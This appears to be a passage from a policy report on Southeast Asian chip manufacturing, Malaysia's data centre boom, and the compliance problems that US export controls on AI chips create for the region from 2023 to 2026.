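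American rules have also changed since Wihardja and Tan wrote. They worried about a Biden plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Washington never enforced the plan and has now repealed it, as Park (2026) reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24. But the rule that repealed it, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts AI chips for data centres and tightens checks on chip factories. A fab or packaging company that handles an advanced logic chip whose designer lacks American approval must presume the chip is restricted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says the rule leaves companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A packaging firm in Penang might therefore turn down an order from a designer it does not know.

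### Neighbours as competitors

Lee is cautious about the region itself as well as the great powers. He expects "zero-sum competition" for investment and skilled workers. Malaysia loses engineers to Singapore, and Vietnam could be short of tens of thousands by 2030. Even Singapore, where chips account for almost half of manufacturing output, is "still largely a technology taker". It depends on foreign multinationals for its place in the industry, and its few competitive local companies mostly serve foreign customers. This is a weakness because executives in California or Taiwan can decide to build the next fab elsewhere. But foreign ownership has probably also helped keep the region's chips free of American tariffs, so ending this dependence would carry some risk for Singapore.

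The term "zero-sum" fits the competition for engineers better than the competition for factories. CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines as specialists in different parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and a growing market can support factories in more than one country. Yet Walker found that multinationals were "incentive shopping", approaching several governments to find the best offer. This may win one country a factory, but it raises what taxpayers across the region pay for the factories they get.

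ASEAN adopted a non-binding Framework for Integrated Semiconductor Supply Chain in 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship. Tan and Wihardja suggest that members divide the work. Singapore could lead in advanced research, Malaysia could move into chip design and advanced packaging, and the Philippines could design certain types of chip. Thailand and Vietnam would take large-scale assembly and specialised products such as chips for electric vehicles. The region would concentrate on mature chips, which use older manufacturing processes, and share research centres and standard qualifications for workers. Doarest and Wihardja likewise prefer a regional research hub, perhaps in Singapore, to a subsidy race that most members cannot afford.

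The plan makes economic sense, but some governments would have to accept the less valuable work. Vietnam announced its first fab in 2026, which suggests it does not intend to stay in assembly. Walker thinks the framework will have limited effect because it is non-binding, and proposes an ASEAN body to coordinate investment and make incentives more transparent. That would address the bidding directly, but a government that expected to win the next factory would have little reason to disclose its offer.

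Another problem is that Malaysia has often written good plans and then lost momentum, as Cassey Lee and Francis Hutchinson observe in ISEAS's *Malaysia's Semiconductor Industry* (2026). The country's chip industry employs almost 260,000 people, and pay has risen over the past twelve years, but firms there still develop little cutting-edge technology.

Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects to starting from the rivalry. In *Great Power Competition in Technology*, written for the ASEAN Studies Centre, she accepts that governments must respond to the two powers in the short term. For the longer term, she wants them to begin with what the region's people need and to stop viewing technology mainly through economics. She would also involve groups beyond government and business, and learn from Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Her examples are language models and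 data governance, so she offers a trade minister little help in deciding whether to bid for a chip factory. But her objection reveals a gap in most of the chip papers, which measure exports and investment but rarely cover who gets the jobs or what else the subsidies could have paid for.

### Evidence that could settle it

The value that each country adds to the chips it exports is a better test than export growth of whether Fong or the more cautious writers are right, because the AI boom would have raised exports with or without the rivalry. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's and Singapore's exports both grew by over 20% in July. If the value added rises as fast as exports, the region is getting richer from the contest, but if it lags, local factories are mostly handling more of other countries' chips. Current estimates are too far apart to show which is happening. Doarest and Wihardja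 cite 6% as semiconductor production's share of Malaysia's GDP, while Walker cites estimates that attribute a quarter of the economy to the industry.

Plans for new fabs are an early and rather discouraging sign for the region. The industry association SEMI (2026) expects 64 new fabs to start operating across Asia by 2029, only six of them in Southeast Asia.

Researchers could also track investment after each new American rule, counting new commitments rather than openings because companies commit to fabs years in advance. The November rule allows a comparison within Malaysia. The new checks cover packaging firms that handle advanced logic chips, but not those that package simpler chips for cars and appliances. If investors pull back only from the first group, the controls are the likely cause. For the equipment makers, the key figure is Singapore's sales to China, which were $6.4 billion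 before the December 2024 controls.

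## Data centres and US chip controls: can a country host both powers?

A chip factory in Penang can sell to American and Chinese customers who have no contact with each other. Data centres bring the two powers' companies closer together, since both may run servers in the same district or even the same building, often on the same American chips. Malaysia is the region's main test of whether this arrangement can last.

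### How Malaysia became a host

*Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026), a paper in ISEAS's Trends series, reports that Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion from large American and Chinese cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) gives a much higher total of nearly $100 billion since 2021. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites official approvals of RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 alone, over a third of all the investment Malaysia approved. Chai's figure covers the big cloud companies, while approvals include unbuilt projects, which may explain much of the gap.

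Chai uses process tracing, which reconstructs one case step by step to work out which events led to the outcome. His account runs from 2017 to 2026. He finds that Malaysian officials responded to events abroad with a series of small measures, which helped secure the big investments, but never adopted a full policy for the sector. One of those events was Singapore's moratorium on new data centres from 2019 to 2022, which benefited Malaysia, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*. Process tracing is a good way to explain how the boom happened, but it can't show whether Malaysia would have done better with a full policy.

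Chai thinks the improvisation left Malaysia with an incoherent strategy. National plans aim for an "AI Nation", but the documents officials work from treat data centres as foreign-owned assets to attract and attach conditions to. He writes that Malaysia has "chosen to be a host nation". In *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the region's economies, similarly lists limited domestic value added among the boom's problems.

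### Who is inside the buildings

When Microsoft builds a data centre for its own cloud, its ownership is public. In colocation, an operator owns the building and power supply and rents space to tenants, who bring their own servers. The tenants' names are often not public, even though the operator's is. A count of the big cloud companies in Malaysia suggests a balance between American and Chinese firms, but it misses any Chinese company that rents space from a Malaysian, Singaporean or American operator. Once colocation is included, Chai argues, Chinese workloads "may rival or exceed American ones".

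The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero gives an independent estimate of China's share in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). She calculates that 84% of ASEAN's data centres are colocation. From known owners and tenants, she links 32% of the live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is already above 45%. Chinese workloads in Malaysia therefore probably rival American ones. Her estimate does not establish that they exceed them, because the figures measure capacity rather than work done and count Chinese owners as well as Chinese users.

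Chai bases his claim about colocation on corporate filings. A listed operator may have to disclose its largest customers, the capacity they have committed to and their share of its revenue. Such a filing can show that a Chinese company has taken most of a site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It will not usually show which chips are in the racks, whether the tenant is training an AI model or streaming videos, or whether it has let somebody else use the machines. Some filings describe a major customer without naming it, and private companies may publish very little. Chai's evidence is good evidence that Malaysia hosts both powers, but it can't show whether anyone has broken American controls, because those depend on details that filings tend to leave out.

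### Power, water and land

Chai also warns that water and power are "becoming binding constraints". Mustaffa quotes the trade minister as saying that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than Peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak demand of about 20,000 megawatts. Actual use is likely to be much lower. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may reserve more electricity than they need to lock in the price, with half of it set aside for Chinese clients.

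Data centres can need up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to IntelliNews' *Malaysia shifts from Singapore overflow hub to regional AI data centre powerhouse*. The government now rejects nearly 30% of proposals because they fail its water and electricity standards. Francis Hutchinson of ISEAS had earlier urged caution about Johor's land, since a data centre takes a site that could go to a factory, which would usually employ more people. These limits would force Malaysia to choose between some American and Chinese projects even if Washington objected to neither.

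### The American rules, from 2023 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has changed its policy several times. The rule that matters most to Chinese subsidiaries dates from November 2023. It requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself is in Malaysia.

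The Biden administration's three-tier plan for AI chips, formally the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would also have controlled exports of some AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May as the general deadline for compliance. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a US plan to require licences for Nvidia's advanced chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Tham Siew Yean, a visiting senior fellow at ISEAS, wrote soon afterwards in Fulcrum's *Saving Malaysia’s AI Dream Amid Shifting US Tech and Trade Policies* that Washington had not formally issued the requirement. No such requirement took effect until November 2026. In the meantime, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy towards China itself. Its *Revision to License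 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance about buyers with Chinese parent companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the test of a buyer's ultimate ownership had applied since 2023. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, instead describes the May guidance in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* as closing a loophole by shifting the test from the buyer's location to its ultimate ownership. The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the ownership test to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule.

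Some Chinese companies apparently bought chips through overseas subsidiaries in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports one source's guess that hundreds of thousands of servers were involved. So Mako is right that the guidance mattered in practice, but the test was not new.

The November 2026 measure has been in force since 19 November, although Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, wrote that the United States had "proposed" it. It is the same rule that tightened checks on chip factories. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments and can be revised later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

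The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a company with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. It also covers remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could previously rent time on them. Now anyone supplying chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the centre will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power.

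BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, enough to fill only about 95 eight-chip servers. Sara Loo of ISEAS writes in Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability* that the largest type of data centre generally has at least 5,000 servers.

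Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could presumably keep using servers in Johor to recommend videos, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance trained a large language model there.

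### Tracing a buyer to its parent

Suppose a distributor in Singapore gets an order for 1,000 Nvidia chips from Selat Compute, an invented company in Johor. The Malaysian company register shows that Selat's only shareholder is Coral Holdings, in the British Virgin Islands. The islands do not publish shareholder lists, so the distributor asks Selat for a certified copy of Coral's list. That list includes a technology company in Hangzhou.

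Selat is a Malaysian company with a Malaysian address, but its ultimate parent is Chinese, so the sale has needed an American licence since 2023. A distributor who checked only the delivery address would have missed this. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises exporters to identify the parent and its headquarters before shipping.

Suppose the Hangzhou company sells 60% of Coral to a Singaporean fund that keeps its investors' names confidential. Selat's ultimate parent might then be Singaporean, or it might be another Chinese company that controls the fund. A distributor who checked Selat's ownership in March might not hear about a sale in June.

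Selat could also rent computing power from a Malaysian-owned data centre instead of buying chips. The data centre now has to trace Selat's ownership in the same way and add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster warns that if the data centre shares workloads with other sites, BIS may count them together.

Pacific Forum, an American research institute, describes a Malaysian data centre that uses recent Nvidia servers and was developed by the local company YTL with China's GDS. One customer is Sea, a Singaporean company with some Chinese shareholders. A minority Chinese stake would not by itself give Sea a Chinese parent, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects data centres to check for indirect ownership and control.

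### Institutional capacity and political will

Mako argues that for many of the region's governments "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". Regulators often lack reliable ownership records and the specialists to interpret them, and Chinese companies' structures change with each merger or reorganisation. He wants governments to build their own expertise, coordinate their export controls and tell both powers where their red lines are.

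Selat's case supports him, but Malaysia's record suggests that political will matters too. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' notice to the trade ministry. Mako takes this as a sign that Malaysia preferred tighter controls to a reputation as a weak link. But the permit covers only chips that leave the country or pass through it, not those that a Chinese company uses inside a Johor data centre. Better-trained officials would not have closed that gap, because Malaysia had not decided to close it and had good commercial reasons to want Chinese tenants.

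Thailand is more exposed. According to Mako, US authorities alleged in May 2026 that a Bangkok company had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme. If the allegation is true, complicated offshore ownership would only partly explain the diversion, because the government already had reason to know the company. Ang reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce has since promised closer scrutiny of data centres.

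Mako considers Singapore much better placed, with strong export controls and a mature data centre industry. Yet Megaspeed, the main company in the largest current case, is headquartered there. Ang reports allegations that it passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its subsidiary's premises found server racks without the chips. On 24 November Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia then told data centres not to host or serve them. The case strengthens Mako's argument for regional coordination, because regulators in different countries may each see only part of the evidence, such as the chip order or the empty racks.

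Mako also expects American controls to spread from chips to AI models, citing the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which Simanjuntak and Wong et al. also describe. But Washington has since lifted that order, and the November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on models. A sudden order also poses a different problem from a permanent licensing system that local regulators would have to help enforce.

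### What compliance can secure

A country that follows American rules closely could lose Chinese investment, as Mako acknowledges. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved around RM38 billion of investment from China and about RM60 billion from the United States. Beijing also has a reason to press host governments to keep data centres open to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero cites estimates that Chinese companies rent 23% of China's computing power abroad, two thirds of it in Southeast Asia, or about 15% of the total.

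Compliance has not secured a supply of chips either. Malaysia had its permit, and Singapore had its export controls and had joined Pax Silica, but BIS imposed the same licence requirement on both as on Thailand and Indonesia. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Kevin Chen (2026) of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore sees Washington as increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even when this harms its partners. ISEAS does not appear to have published a response to the November rule yet.

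Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce ends on 10 January. China has leverage in those talks through its dominance of rare earths. Even if Malaysian officials correctly trace every tenant's owners, the two powers could still change the terms without them.

The main reason to comply is that refusing would probably do more harm. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher chip licensing. Compliance should also protect the American part of the industry, since US cloud companies are exempt from the new country licences. It would protect Malaysian and Singaporean operators less, because they now need licences even if they have no Chinese customers.

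Lenders had become nervous before BIS announced the rule. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on 13 November that banking executives said about half the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become "more selective", and that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. The former project manager thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never materialise. He is an anonymous source, but his guess is believable given how much of Malaysia's existing capacity has links to China. Southeast Asian banks would bear part of the loss because they are the largest known lenders to the region's data centres.

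Malaysia can still host companies from both powers, but the rule restricts Chinese AI work on American chips, which was a large part of the region's appeal. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes Southeast Asia as a potential meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand. Chinese tenants could bring Chinese chips instead, but Garcia Herrero puts the performance of leading Huawei and Cambricon chips 55% to 75% below that of the H100. A tenant would need roughly two to four times as many chips for the same work, and probably more of the electricity that Malaysia is already short of. Washington's 2025 guidance against Chinese AI chips is a further deterrent.

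BIS says it will decide case by case whether to grant licences for data centres with Chinese customers. If it grants many, Chinese companies could keep training models in Johor under American supervision. If it refuses most, operators will have to replace those customers or limit how much computing power they can buy.
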